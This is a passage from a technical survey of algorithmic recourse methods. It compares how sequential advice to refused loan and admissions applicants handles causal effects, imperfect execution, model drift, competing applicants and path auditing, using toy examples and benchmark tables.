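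Kanamori and colleagues compared OrdCE with a simpler method that chooses the changes first and then orders them by taking the easiest next step each time. They used four datasets and estimated the effects between features with an algorithm that assumes linear relationships. In one diabetes case, both methods recommended the same four changes, but OrdCE's order reduced the total effort from 0.825 to 0.528. OrdCE's average was also equal or lower in every comparison on the objective it directly minimises, as expected. The solver had a limit of 300 seconds per person and used 287 seconds on average in the slowest setting, so it must often have stopped before proving that its answer was the best.

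#### Discounts and genetic search

Naumann and Ntoutsi calculate the cost of an action as its effort multiplied by a discount between 0 and 1. In their example, a person wants a degree, a job as a developer and a move to the United States. The total cost is 27.5 if she moves first, then gets the job and then the degree, because she pays American tuition and looks for work without a degree. It is 22.5 if she gets the degree first, then moves and then gets the job.

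When several features affect an action, the method averages their discounts, which can give odd results. Suppose a degree halves the cost of getting a job. If the builder also records that location matters, and the applicant lives somewhere with no advantage, the method averages 0.5 and 1 to get 0.75. Her cost rises by 50%, although her situation hasn't changed. A discount also can't make an action impossible, so requiring a certificate takes a separate rule.

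A genetic algorithm searches for sequences by combining and altering earlier candidates. It returns a set of plans that balance total cost, the distance between start and end, and how often each feature changes. Naumann and Ntoutsi report that their search is more efficient than an existing method and finds lower-cost plans. In the PEAR tests described earlier, where the method is called CSCF, its plans had low costs, but it often failed to find a valid one.

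#### Learning a policy for everyone

These searches start again for each applicant. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for any state, so a lender can train it once and use it for everyone. In the toy case, we can build one by working backwards from approval. The lowest cost of getting approval is 1 from Q, 3 from P (2 for the trainee job and 1 for the raise), and 4 from A. At each state, the policy gives the action with the lowest sum of its own cost and the remaining cost from the state it leads to. A policy based only on immediate improvement in the model's output would never recommend the course.

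Realistic features produce too many states to list, so reinforcement learning estimates the remaining cost, or a similar value, by trying actions on many simulated people. FastAR, by Verma and colleagues, learns a policy this way. FARE, an earlier method from De Toni's group, also searches through possible continuations before choosing an action, and a version called EFARE adds a readable rule that explains each recommendation.

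A policy can give advice quickly and continue from an unexpected state, but its advice depends on how the builder described the actions. It can also optimise the wrong thing, as FARE did in the PEAR tests when it ignored how difficult each action was for the individual.

#### Where the searches use data

| Method | Models it can handle | What the builder supplies | Support in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
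| Program synthesis | differentiable models, such as neural networks | actions, preconditions and costs | no term for it |
| OrdCE | linear models, tree ensembles and some neural networks | effects of features on one another | optional distance based on correlations |
| Genetic search | any | actions, rules and discounts | no term for it |
| FastAR | any | actions and costs | optional penalty for leaving the data |
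| FARE | any | actions and a causal graph | no term for it |

OrdCE's optional distance applies to the total change, so it doesn't check the states in between. Leaving out data support can change the plan in the toy example. If every raise cost 0.5, the lowest-cost plan would be the course followed by two raises, for a total of 2. The search would choose this plan, which takes the applicant to (2, 3), whether or not the lender had data on anyone there.

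Ramakrishnan and colleagues took 16 sketches of cats that a network didn't recognise and let their method add as many as six lines to each. The method succeeded with 11, but some of the added lines looked arbitrary and seemed to exploit quirks of the network. A builder can reduce this risk by allowing an action only if the next state meets a minimum density.

### What happens after an intervention

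In these examples, the builder wrote down the effects of each action. Causal recourse, which Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera proposed, instead calculates them from a structural causal model. The survey by Karimi and colleagues distinguishes between asking which profile would have got the loan and asking which actions would have led the person to that profile. The lender's model is enough to answer the first question, but the second also requires knowing how the features affect one another.

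In a causal model, an action is an intervention. It sets the value of one feature directly, overriding that feature's usual causes, and the features downstream of it then respond. Suppose, as in the earlier section on distances, that

income = 0.5 × training + background

To find out what would happen if the toy applicant raised her training to 3:

1. Use her current values to find her background term: 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
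2. Set training to 3 and leave the income equation as it is.
3. Calculate her new income: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.

Training alone takes her to Q, and she then needs only one more unit of income from some other action to reach D. If she followed a plan that copied the values at D, she would waste effort finding two.

The equation gives the final effect but not how long it takes. With a training level of 2, it predicts an income of 1.5, but at P her income is still 1. She could pass through P after the course but before it has affected her pay. Beretta (2026) argues in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that recourse should account for such delays, because they can make an action feasible for one person and too slow for another.

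Copying a counterfactual can also fail outright. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. A person has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. If spending stayed the same, an income of 1.5 would be enough. But suppose people spend half of any extra income. Spending would then rise to 0.75, leaving a gap of only 0.75, and the lender would refuse again. The person needs an income of 2. In general, if people spend a share α of extra income, the necessary rise is 1 / (2(1 − α)), and when α is 1 or more, no rise is enough. (The printed inequality has a sign error, but the solution is correct.)

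Skipping the first of the three steps and holding everything else at its current value can give the wrong answer. Suppose a professional licence requires both a degree and a pass in an aptitude test that half of all people would pass. An applicant without a degree can't have the licence, so her lack of one is no evidence of how she would do in the test. If she gets the degree, she has a 50% chance of getting the licence. A method that holds the licence at "no" would give her no chance. Plečko and colleagues present an abstract example with the same structure and the same two answers.

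The calculation also needs more than the average effect of an action. In another of their examples, an action raises people's scores by 1 on average, and approval requires a score of 1. A person who hasn't taken the action has a score of 0.5, which is 0.5 above the average for people like her. If she keeps this advantage after acting, her score will be 1.5. If the action turns advantages into equal disadvantages, her score will be 0.5, which is still too low for approval. Under both assumptions, the scores for the population as a whole are the same, so even a randomised trial comparing people who took the action with people who didn't could not show which assumption is correct.

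### When conditions change between decisions

The three steps assume that the person's background term is the same when she reapplies. Plečko and colleagues drop this assumption. Their main example is a student who fails an exam and retakes it two weeks later. The score is

score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

Office hours is 1 if the student went to the teaching assistants for help and 0 otherwise. The other three terms vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 1.

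Suppose the student skipped office hours and scored 0. If everything else stayed the same, going to office hours would raise the score to exactly 1, and the student would certainly pass. But stress and sleep can change in two weeks. If ability stays the same and the other two are drawn again, the score after going to office hours has a mean of 1 and a variance of 10/3, so the chance of passing is only 50%. Without office hours, the chance is about 29%. To raise it to 90%, an action would have to add about 3.3 to the score.

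Plečko and colleagues therefore look for the lowest-cost action that gives the person a high enough probability of approval, given what the lender has observed. Two people with the same record can still have different chances. If we knew that this student's ability was 1, and that a bad fortnight explained the low score, the chance of passing after office hours would be about 92%. (The printed figure is 76%, because the calculation leaves out the factor of 2 on ability.)

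#### What data the method needs

The lender can use its existing records if a condition called post-recourse stability holds. Lasting characteristics such as ability must stay the same, as must the background terms for features that the action doesn't affect. Temporary characteristics such as sleep must follow the same distribution as before. The condition fails if people who try again are under more pressure. If stress rises by 1 on average and sleep falls by 1, the student's chance of passing after office hours drops from 50% to about 14%.

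The method also has to estimate how much of a person's advantage or disadvantage will last. It ranks each person among others for whom the causes, such as training, are the same. A number called τ, from 0 to 1, measures how much this rank persists. Suppose the toy applicant's income is at the 30th percentile for people with her level of training. If τ is 1, she will be at the 30th percentile of the better-trained group after her course, whereas if τ is 0, her new rank will be random.

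| Data available | What the lender can do | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One record per person | Try several values of τ and compare the results | Stability, and a standard formula for how ranks persist |
| Also before-and-after records for some people | Estimate τ and test whether the formula fits | The same, unless the test rejects them |
| Many before-and-after records | Learn directly how later values depend on earlier ones | Neither stability nor the formula |

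All three versions require a correct causal diagram with no hidden factor that affects two features. The lender cannot determine τ from one record per person, no matter how many people it has on file, so the first version gives a range of answers.

Plečko and colleagues tried the first version on a dataset of 10,459 applicants for home equity credit. As expected, lower values of τ gave a wider range of results for each person. The action they tested raised the share of a person's accounts with no late payments to 85% and cut the ratio of balance to credit limit to 20. A borrower could work towards the lower ratio but can't undo a late payment.

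The researchers had no real before-and-after records, so they simulated some from the same data. With 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after pairs, the test usually detected when the formula for persistence was wrong. When stability did not hold, the third version's predictions were more accurate than those of a method that ignored people's earlier values.

Real pairs would be harder to use, because a lender sees later records only for refused people who took action. The method can correct for this if the chance of acting depends only on recorded features and everyone who was refused has some chance of acting. But if unrecorded motivation makes people both more likely to act and more likely to succeed, the results would be too optimistic for less motivated people.

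### Causal knowledge or data density

Critics of causal recourse object that lenders seldom have the knowledge it requires. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary records alone are not enough to identify the causal graph or the equations. Beretta notes that each step from correlations to interventions to individual counterfactuals needs stronger assumptions, many of them untestable, so the most powerful methods can be used in the fewest settings. Errors in the equations can also lead to bad advice. If a unit of training raises income by 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.5, two units would take the toy applicant to an income of 1.4, not the 2 she expected.

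A density method needs no such equations, but it can recommend an action that is correlated with a better outcome without causing it. Suppose wealthy parents pay for their children's training and also find them well-paid jobs, while training by itself does not affect income. The records could still show many people at P, Q and D. A density-based search would recommend this path to the applicant, and she would finish her training with an income of 1.

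De Toni and colleagues avoid part of the problem with PEAR, which only requires a person to judge whether one change would make another easier. She may not know whether a degree would raise her salary, but she may be able to say whether it would make a raise easier to get. However, each action in PEAR changes one feature and leaves the others alone, so the method would not account for the extra spending in the loan example.

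Causal knowledge can also show whether an action improves anything besides the decision. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts, which can raise a credit score without making the person more likely to repay. They model the effect of each action on the person's true creditworthiness as well as on the features. In their experiments on credit data, models that accounted for these effects gave people less reason to game the system. Density doesn't reveal this difference, because dummy accounts may be common among approved applicants.

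But a causal model can also recommend states far outside the data. With an effect of 0.5, the toy equation predicts that a training level of 5 would bring an income of 3 without a raise. Nobody in the toy records has more than 3 units of training, so the prediction assumes that the relationship stays linear beyond that level. A density check would flag this plan for review.

The objection to causal methods is strongest when they require exact equations. A builder needs some causal knowledge anyway to put actions in order, because density alone doesn't show which step should come first. An employer can easily confirm that a job requires a certificate, but the certificate's effect on pay is much harder to estimate. The builder can enforce the requirement and test the plan with a range of effects. If each unit of training raises income by between 0 and 0.5, the toy applicant will have an income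 between 1 and 2 after two units. The lender can tell her before she enrols that she will still need another 1 to 2 units of income.

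## Preparing for imperfect execution and changed models

A forecast of what the applicant still needs assumes that she will reach each target and that the lender's requirement will stay the same. The path through P and Q to D has no room for error, because D lies exactly on the approval line:

| What happens | Where she ends up | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Her last raise is 0.8 instead of 1 | (3, 2.8) | refuse |
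| She stops after getting the trainee job | Q | refuse |
| The course overruns by a year, and the employer has ended its trainee scheme | P | refuse |
| The lender retrains its model, which now requires an income of 3.2 | D | refuse |

The obvious remedy is a safety margin, such as aiming for an income of 3.25 instead of 3, but the right margin depends on the length of the path.

### How small errors add up

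Suppose each step leaves the applicant's income off target by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, so after k steps the total error has a standard deviation of 0.1√k. If she aims for an income of 3 + m, her chance of approval is

Φ(m / (0.1√k))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. With no margin, the chance is 50% for a path of any length. The last two columns of the table add a tendency to fall short by 0.05 at each step.

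| Steps | Approved with a margin of 0.25 | Margin for a 95% chance | Approved with a margin of 0.25, if people fall short | Margin for a 95% chance, if people fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.16 | 98% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 89% | 0.33 | 60% | 0.53 |
| 16 | 73% | 0.66 | 8% | 1.46 |

A margin of 0.25 is larger than necessary on a one-step path and far too small on a long one. A consistent shortfall does more damage than random error because it grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random error grows with the square root of that number.

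These figures assume that nobody corrects mistakes along the way. If the applicant checks her income after every step and adjusts the next one to make up for any error, only the last error remains, and the margins in the first row are enough for any path. On a long path, checking progress can therefore help more than a large margin. Some errors are harder to correct. If she leaves the course with a training level of 1.9, she can't get the trainee job, and a higher income target doesn't help.

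### How ROSE models imperfect steps

Earlier methods for robust recourse usually add noise only at the end point, and use the same amount for every path. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) presents ROSE (robust sequential recourse), which adds noise at each step.

*The shape of the noise.* If a person aims for state x, ROSE draws the state x′ that she actually reaches from

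p(x′) ∝ N(x′; x, σ²I) · K(x′)

The first factor is a bell curve centered on the target, with variance σ² in every feature, and K is the estimated density of the data. If two states are equally far from the target but have densities of 0.5 and 0.01, she is 50 times as likely to end up near the first.

This noise can be biased in one direction. If density falls as income rises, in proportion to exp(−b × income), multiplying the bell curve by this density gives another bell curve, centred bσ² below the target. With σ = 0.1 and b = 5, people land 0.05 short on average, which is the shortfall in the table above.

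*Accumulation.* The variance at step i is

σᵢ² = (‖aᵢ‖ / u) · σ²

where ‖aᵢ‖ is the size of the step and u is the size of a standard one. A step four times as large has twice the typical error. The next action then starts from the state she reached, instead of the one she was aiming for. In an example with synthetic data, a one-step path failed 3% of the time and a two-step path of twice the length failed 12% of the time.

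With ordinary bell-curve noise, splitting a step into smaller ones would not change the total variance. It can matter in ROSE because the data can pull the person off course again at each new state.

*The decision process.* ROSE treats the search as a Markov decision process, a standard way to model a series of choices with uncertain results:

| Part | In ROSE |
|---|---|
| State | A complete set of feature values |
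| Action | A change to one feature |
| Transition | The intended new state, plus noise |
| Reward | 100 × (1 − invalidation rate) if the model approves and the rate is below 25%; otherwise, the model's probability of approval |

The invalidation rate is the share of noisy attempts at a path that end in refusal. To estimate it, Xuan and colleagues simulate the whole path many times, adding new noise after each action, and count the refusals. (Their printed pseudocode returns the share of approvals instead.) If 10% of the attempts fail, the reward is 90. The much smaller reward for other states guides the search towards approval, and a discount of 1% per step favours shorter paths.

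"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action. This lets ROSE use reinforcement learning to learn one policy for everyone, as FastAR does in the setting without noise. Training took up to an hour per dataset, and ROSE then needed less than a second per person.

### How ROSE compared with seven other methods

Xuan and colleagues tested ROSE on 257 refused people from German Credit, 200 from Adult and 104 from COMPAS, using neural networks as the decision models. Four of the seven comparison methods do not allow for noise: the 2017 formula, Growing Spheres (a random search), DiCE and FastAR. The other three, CoGS, PROBE and CROCO, allow for it at the end point. The cost in this table is the total change, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1.

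| Method | Invalidation rate: German | Invalidation rate: Adult | Invalidation rate: COMPAS | Cost: German | Cost: Adult | Cost: COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 formula | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Growing Spheres | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| DiCE | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 0.84 |
| FastAR | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| CoGS | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
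| PROBE | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 1.38 | 12.24 | 0.53 |
| CROCO | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 1.37 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| ROSE, noise at the end only | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| ROSE, noise at every step | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

ROSE with noise at every step had the lowest invalidation rate on German Credit and Adult, and tied for the lowest on COMPAS with the version that adds noise only at the end. It changed about two features per person on German Credit and one on the other datasets. On German Credit, Adult and COMPAS respectively, DiCE changed an average of 7.8, 5.2 and 3.3 features, and CROCO changed 20, 6 and 4.

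PROBE shows the risk of a margin that ignores path length. On German Credit, when the researchers added Gaussian noise once, at the end, PROBE kept its invalidation rate to 0.24, partly by requiring large changes. The rate rose to 0.70 when they added noise at every step.

ROSE found a valid path for only 71% of people on German Credit, so its results there are weaker than they look. If 77% of noisy attempts at those paths succeed, about 55% of all refused people would be approved. DiCE found a path for everyone, and about 68% would be approved, though they would have to change four times as many features at twice the cost. CROCO, the closest competitor on invalidation rate, found a path for only 49%.

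Xuan and colleagues also treated every feature as actionable, so a path that changes a single feature may change someone's age or sex. A fair test for applicants would add the rules in A(x), which would probably lower ROSE's success rate.

A large enough margin can remove nearly all the risk, but it makes the path much more costly. In a separate test with logistic regression, ROAR, a method designed to withstand changes to the model, had invalidation rates of 0.00, 0.06 and 0.00. Its paths on German Credit had an average cost of 10.56, about 33 times that of ROSE's paths. With a neural network, the average ROAR path could be longer than the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the data.

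### What simulated noise leaves out

Nobody followed a path in these tests, and the researchers chose the amount of noise, so the results can't show how often real applicants would fail. The researchers also tested ROSE with the same kind of noise it trained on. But ROSE did well against bell-curve noise at the end point too, with invalidation rates of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.09, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the shape of the noise.

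Some of the assumptions also seem doubtful. Xuan and colleagues justify accumulating noise partly by citing evidence that people follow instructions less closely over time. In their model, however, a step of a given size has the same variance whether it is the first or the tenth. Nobody in the model gives up, and someone who has missed two targets is no more likely to miss the third unless she has reached a state where the data make a miss more likely.

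The link between density and error is also uncertain. An applicant's raise may be too small because her employer has a tight budget, which has nothing to do with how many people in the lender's records earn slightly less. StEP's noise test relied on assumptions that were not supported by observations of people.

To check such assumptions, a lender would need to record both the recommended and the actual change at each step, including for people who gave up. It could then estimate whether people usually fall short, whether one miss predicts another and which steps cause the most trouble.

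The tests also fix the list of actions in advance, so the simulated person follows the original plan even after a large error. ROSE might have lower invalidation rates in practice than in these tests if people come back for advice after each step.

### Stopping part way and asking again

Coming back for new advice has its own risks. Zhou calls the cycle of partial changes and repeated applications iterative partial fulfilment. For a numerical feature, a person at x who receives the target x′ moves to

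(1 − u)x + ux′

where u is her level of effort, from 0 to 1. Each categorical change happens with probability u. If the target stays the same, she has covered a share 1 − (1 − u)ᵗ of the distance after t rounds.

At an effort of 0.5, someone aiming for an income of exactly 3 gets closer every round but never arrives. Zhou's definition avoids this by letting people complete very small remaining changes in full. With a target of 3.2, a person who starts at 1 passes 3 in the fourth round and stops at 3.06. A margin can therefore save effort for people who apply before they reach their target.

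Zhou proves that the total cost never exceeds the cost of the original advice if the method always returns the nearest counterfactual, or the nearest one from a fixed list. Moving towards the nearest counterfactual shortens the distance to it by the full length of the move and shortens the distance to any other by at most that much, so the nearest counterfactual stays the nearest.

Many methods use approximate searches that don't guarantee this. In one of Zhou's examples, a lender approves people with savings of $10,000 and debt of $1,000, or savings of $40,000 and debt of $4,000. The method recommends the larger amounts to an applicant with savings of $20,000 and debt of $2,000. After she gets halfway, to $30,000 and $3,000, it recommends the smaller amounts. Going halfway again returns her to where she started.

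Random choices can also raise the total cost of recourse. In a simulation with five possible targets, people who put in half the recommended effort each time had a total cost about ten times that of fully following the first recommendation. For people who put in a tenth of the effort, it was more than 40,000 times as high.

The results on real data were milder. Zhou tested 24 combinations of datasets and search methods, using the Adult and German Credit datasets and allowing up to 30 rounds. Most people who made at least 30% of the recommended change each round eventually succeeded. Taking smaller steps raised the total cost by as much as 80% in some combinations on Adult, but lowered it for two of the three search methods on German Credit, probably because people could stop as soon as they crossed the boundary. In most settings, low effort increased the number of rounds more for women, non-white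 people and single people than for their comparison groups.

A lender can prevent the extra cost by remembering the applicant's last target and giving her a new one only if the remaining cost is lower. Each step then reduces the remaining cost by the cost of that step, and a new target can only reduce it further, so her total cost never exceeds that of the first plan. This assumes that the model and the costs stay the same. Zhou doubts that storing earlier counterfactuals would help much with real models, which can have many competing targets, but remembering one target per applicant is enough for this guarantee. Applicants could give the lender the information it needs by choosing to disclose earlier applications, as Zhou suggests.

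#### Is she better off where she stops?

Zhou measures the total cost and whether people eventually get approval. An applicant who stops for good also needs to know what her efforts have gained her. Using the action costs from the previous section, the toy path looks like this:

| She stops at | Spent so far | Cost still to come | What she has gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | a course, but no extra income |
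| Q | 3 | 1 | more training and a better income |
| D | 4 | 0 | the same training as Q, a higher income and the loan |

The remaining cost falls at every stop, but the applicant isn't necessarily better off. Q could be worth reaching even if she never gets the loan, but P may not be. If one in five people gives up at P and one in five of the rest gives up at Q, 20% end at P, 16% at Q and 64% at D.

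A builder could prefer paths whose early steps have some value of their own. Zhou suggests telling people what may happen if they reapply after making only some of the changes. But applying early may incur a fee or slightly lower the applicant's credit score.

### When conditions change along the way

Applicants who follow the advice perfectly can still fail if trends such as inflation or a weakening job market change their features along the way. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* proves that for any fixed margin, some combination of trend and delay will make the advice fail, even if the lender's model stays the same. If the applicant's income loses 0.1 of its value every six months, a margin of 0.3 is gone after a year and a half.

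Recomputing the advice doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the new advice also takes time to follow. Suppose each step takes six months and the income the lender requires rises by 0.2 in that time. The applicant reaches D after 18 months, when the requirement is 3.6. The lender tells her to aim for 3.6, but by the time she gets there the requirement is 3.8. If the lender keeps giving her the current figure, she will be 0.2 short each time she reaches it. If the lender had forecast the increase, it could have told her at D to aim for 3.8, which she could reach in one more step.

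*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* proposes a method that uses such a forecast. The method samples possible future versions of the person from a model fitted to past data, finds the version for whom the proposed action works least well, and adjusts the action until it is expected to work for all of them. The builder has to specify how long the action will take and repeat the calculation for each delay.

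The researchers tested this on three datasets after adding trends to them. The table shows the share of recommendations that worked at time 50, when the data for fitting the forecast ended, and at time 100. The middle method is the causal method without a forecast that did best at time 100.

| Dataset | 2017 formula with a margin: time 50 | Time 100 | Causal method with a margin: time 50 | Time 100 | With a forecast: time 50 | Time 100 |
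|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 99% | 93% | 98% | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 51% | 80–100% | 79–87% | 100% | 78% |
| Loan | 91% | 17% | 78% | 39% | 82% | 72% |

The range for COMPAS covers two sizes of margin, and the smaller margin did better at both times. The forecast helped most on the Loan data, where people could change their income and savings and the trend affected income. The forecasting method recommended changing income, while the other methods did not. However, results varied widely around the average of 72%, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across ten runs. On COMPAS, the forecast underestimated the trend and did no better than a margin by time 100.

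A retrained model adds a second source of change. For a model that multiplies features by weights and adds the results, the change in a person's score is

(new weights − old weights) · new features + old weights · (new features − old features)

Suppose the toy model's score changes from income − 3 to 0.95 × income − 3, while the applicant's income slips from 3 to 2.9. The new weight lowers her score by 0.145 and the lost income lowers it by 0.1, so she is 0.245 short. A lender that tracks the two parts separately can see how much of the problem it has caused itself. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* gives an upper bound with the same two parts, but its experiments kept the classifier fixed, so they don't show how the forecasting method would cope with retraining. (The printed bound also leaves out a factor for the size of the weights in the second part.)

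### When other applicants follow advice too

A requirement can also rise because people follow the advice. Suppose a doctoral programme has two places and four applicants, and the lowest successful score is 0.51. The two rejected applicants are advised to reach 0.51, and both do. When they reapply the next year, a new applicant has a higher score, so at least one of them is rejected again. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to argue that advice has to account for how everyone else will respond.

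The simulation starts with 20 applicants. In each round it accepts the top nine and adds ten new ones. Refused applicants may give up, fail to make a change or wait before reapplying. One learned policy sets a target score for all of them, and another determines how each person can reach it, favoring features that people find easier to change. The aim is advice that stays valid for T rounds.

Ceccon and colleagues measure two things:

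- *Reliability* is the share of people accepted among those who reapply after fully carrying out their advice.
- *Feasibility* is the share of recently refused people who reapply after fully carrying out their advice.

With the latest cutoff as its target, an established method for linear models had a reliability of only about 0.4. The next table compares feasibility when every method has a reliability of about 0.95. "Fixed margin" means adding the same amount to the latest cutoff every time.

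| Setting | Both learned policies | Learned target only | Fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid for 1 round, easier changes | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Valid for 5 rounds, easier changes | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Valid for 1 round, harder changes | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Valid for 5 rounds, harder changes | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The learned target does better partly because it can fall below the latest cutoff. In one run, the target was 0.60 when the latest cutoff was 0.63, and everyone who reached 0.60 got in. The fixed margin always put the target 0.06 above the latest cutoff, even when competition was about to ease.

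More reliable advice doesn't create more places. In a test with applicants based on German Credit, using the latest cutoff gave a reliability of 0.43 and a feasibility of 0.78, while the learned policies gave 0.89 and 0.40. Multiplying each pair gives the share of refused applicants who completed their advice and got in, which was about 34% under the first approach and about 36% under the second. The main difference was in wasted effort, as about 44% completed the advice and still failed under the first approach, compared with about 4% under the second.

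Even this comparison makes the harder targets look better than they are, because the 4% covers only people who completed the advice and leaves out anyone who spent a year trying to reach a harder target and fell short. The simulation also relies on invented rules for when people give up, succeed and reapply. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that real applicants could receive poor advice while the policies are still being trained, and suggest training them on records from earlier recourse systems instead.

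### When to recompute, and when to honour earlier advice

It makes sense to check the path after every step, and whenever the applicant's circumstances or the lender's model change. At P, the trainee job and a raise would cost the applicant 3 more, while two raises would cost 4, so she should continue as planned. If the cost of two raises fell to 2, she should switch to them. The costs of steps she has already taken don't affect this choice.

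The case is harder when she has done everything the lender asked but a new model rejects her application. The lender could recompute her path and ask her to get another raise, or honour its original advice and approve her.

Ceccon and colleagues argue that recourse should be permanent or come with an expiry date, and they compare advice that proves invalid to a broken promise. The applicant has paid for a course and changed jobs because of what the lender told her. The lender decides when to retrain its model and can test the effect on outstanding advice beforehand, while she can do neither. If lenders often go back on their advice, people will also have less reason to follow it.

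Institutions have good reasons not to honour every piece of old advice. The lender may have retrained its model because the old one approved people who later defaulted, and another such loan could hurt the applicant as well as the lender. Honouring old advice can also reward changes that don't matter. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* gives the hypothetical example of a university whose admissions model counts the books an applicant's family owns. Buying 1,000 books would raise the applicant's score without improving their academic ability, and the university should be free to correct that mistake.

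Limited places create a further conflict. If a programme has nine places and twelve people return with valid promises, it cannot keep them all, and keeping nine would leave no places for new applicants. A lender with enough money has more freedom. Suppose it advises 1,000 people, 400 complete the recommended steps and the new model would refuse 5% of those 400. Honouring the advice would mean making 20 loans it would otherwise refuse, and the lender could estimate the likely losses before making any promises.

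An expiry date is a reasonable compromise if it gives people enough time. The toy path takes 18 months, so a one-year promise would expire when the applicant reached Q. Ceccon and colleagues suggest basing the period on expert knowledge and, where possible, on records of how long earlier applicants took to make similar changes. With a longer period, the lender may have to set a harder target to be confident of keeping its promise. In their simulation with easier changes, extending the period from one round to five reduced feasibility from 0.71 to 0.45.

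Within that period, the lender should normally honour the advice if the applicant has met its terms and only the model has changed. To do this, it could store the old model, or just the conditions it gave her, and check her new features against them. It should state any exceptions at the start, such as new evidence that she could not afford the repayments. If the lender won't commit to this, it should tell her before she enrols that the advice is only a forecast, and how often people who followed similar advice later got a loan.

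## Testing and comparing recourse paths

Someone should check a path before a lender presents it as either a forecast or a promise, preferably with software other than the program that found it. A search usually minimises a single total for the whole path, and a path with a low total can still contain a step that nobody could take.

### The audit

1. *Validity.* Run the lender's current model on the final state exactly as the applicant will see it, after any rounding. If possible, estimate the invalidation rate too.
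2. *Constraints.* Check each step against the rules that apply where it starts. Then check the whole path for small changes that add up to a forbidden one.
3. *Data support.* Find the lowest density at any stop and at closely spaced points between stops.
4. *Cost.* Record the total cost and the cost of the most expensive step.
5. *Features per step.* Count the features that change together, and name the action that changes them.
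6. *Reversals.* List every feature that moves one way and later moves back.
7. *Stopping points.* Describe the applicant's situation at each stop if she goes no further.

An applicant should never receive a path that fails either of the first two checks. Paths with low density or reversals need closer review. Someone may sensibly cut her working hours to study and raise them again later, but a clinician would need to review the intensive-care path in which a breathing tube is put back in. The other checks help in choosing between acceptable paths.

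Suppose a careless search finds a second path to D. This path first raises the toy applicant's income from 1 to 2, then adds two units of training in four equal steps to reach Q, and ends with the same raise to D. The midpoint densities of its six steps are 0.05, 0.15, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. Its first stop, (1, 2), is halfway between A and B and has a density of 0.01. Suppose also that P, Q and D have densities above 0.4. Cost here is the total change in the two features.

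| Check | Path through P and Q | Income-first path |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | approve | approve |
| Steps that the rules permit | 3 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| Training never falls | yes | yes |
| Lowest density | 0.4, between P and Q | 0.01, at (1, 2) |
| Total cost | 4 | 4 |
| Most expensive step | 2 | 1 |
| Most features changed in one step | 2 | 1 |
| Reversals | none | none |
| First stop | a course, but no extra income | a state she can't reach |

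The income-first path fails at its first step because income can rise only once her training is at least 2. The five steps after it are permitted, but she can't reach them. On the other path, the step to Q changes two features at once, but the trainee job explains both changes.

Averages hide the problem:

| Average per step | Path through P and Q | Income-first path |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint density | 0.47 | 0.48 |
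| Cost | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Features changed | 1.33 | 1 |

The impossible path looks better on all three. If a lender audited 100 six-step paths, each with one forbidden step, 83% of the steps would pass but none of the paths would work. The lender should therefore report the share of paths on which every step passes, along with the worst step on each path.

Density-weighted length favours the path through P and Q, at 2.68 compared with 5.12. But the jump to B scores 9.21, so a search choosing only between that jump and the income-first path would still return an impossible path. Dividing the training into four steps also lowers the highest step score without making the training any easier. To compare paths fairly, an auditor should add up the step scores over equal periods, such as six months.

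### A benchmark of 27 methods

Ahmed and colleagues compared 27 recourse methods in their 2026 benchmark, Recourse Bench, using four main datasets: Adult, COMPAS, Boston Housing and Credit. For each combination of method, dataset and model, they drew up to 50 people whom the model had refused. They measured the share who got approval, the straight-line distance from the person to the end point, the number of features changed, the average distance from the end point to its five nearest training records, and the running time.

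These are the results for FACE, the 2017 formula and C-CHVAE, the latent-space method that samples from widening shells:

| Dataset and model | Method | Approved | Distance from person | Distance to nearest records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, linear | FACE | 96% | 0.220 | 0.046 |
| COMPAS, linear | 2017 formula | 100% | 0.162 | 0.027 |
| COMPAS, linear | C-CHVAE | 100% | 0.609 | 0.146 |
| COMPAS, neural network | FACE | 84% | 0.073 | 0.005 |
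| COMPAS, neural network | 2017 formula | 74% | 0.070 | 0.011 |
| COMPAS, neural network | C-CHVAE | 100% | 0.345 | 0.148 |
| Credit, linear | FACE | 86% | 0.387 | 0.112 |
| Credit, linear | 2017 formula | 100% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| Credit, linear | C-CHVAE | 100% | 2.118 | 1.037 |
| Credit, neural network | FACE | 90% | 0.470 | 0.148 |
| Credit, neural network | 2017 formula | 70% | 0.165 | 0.213 |
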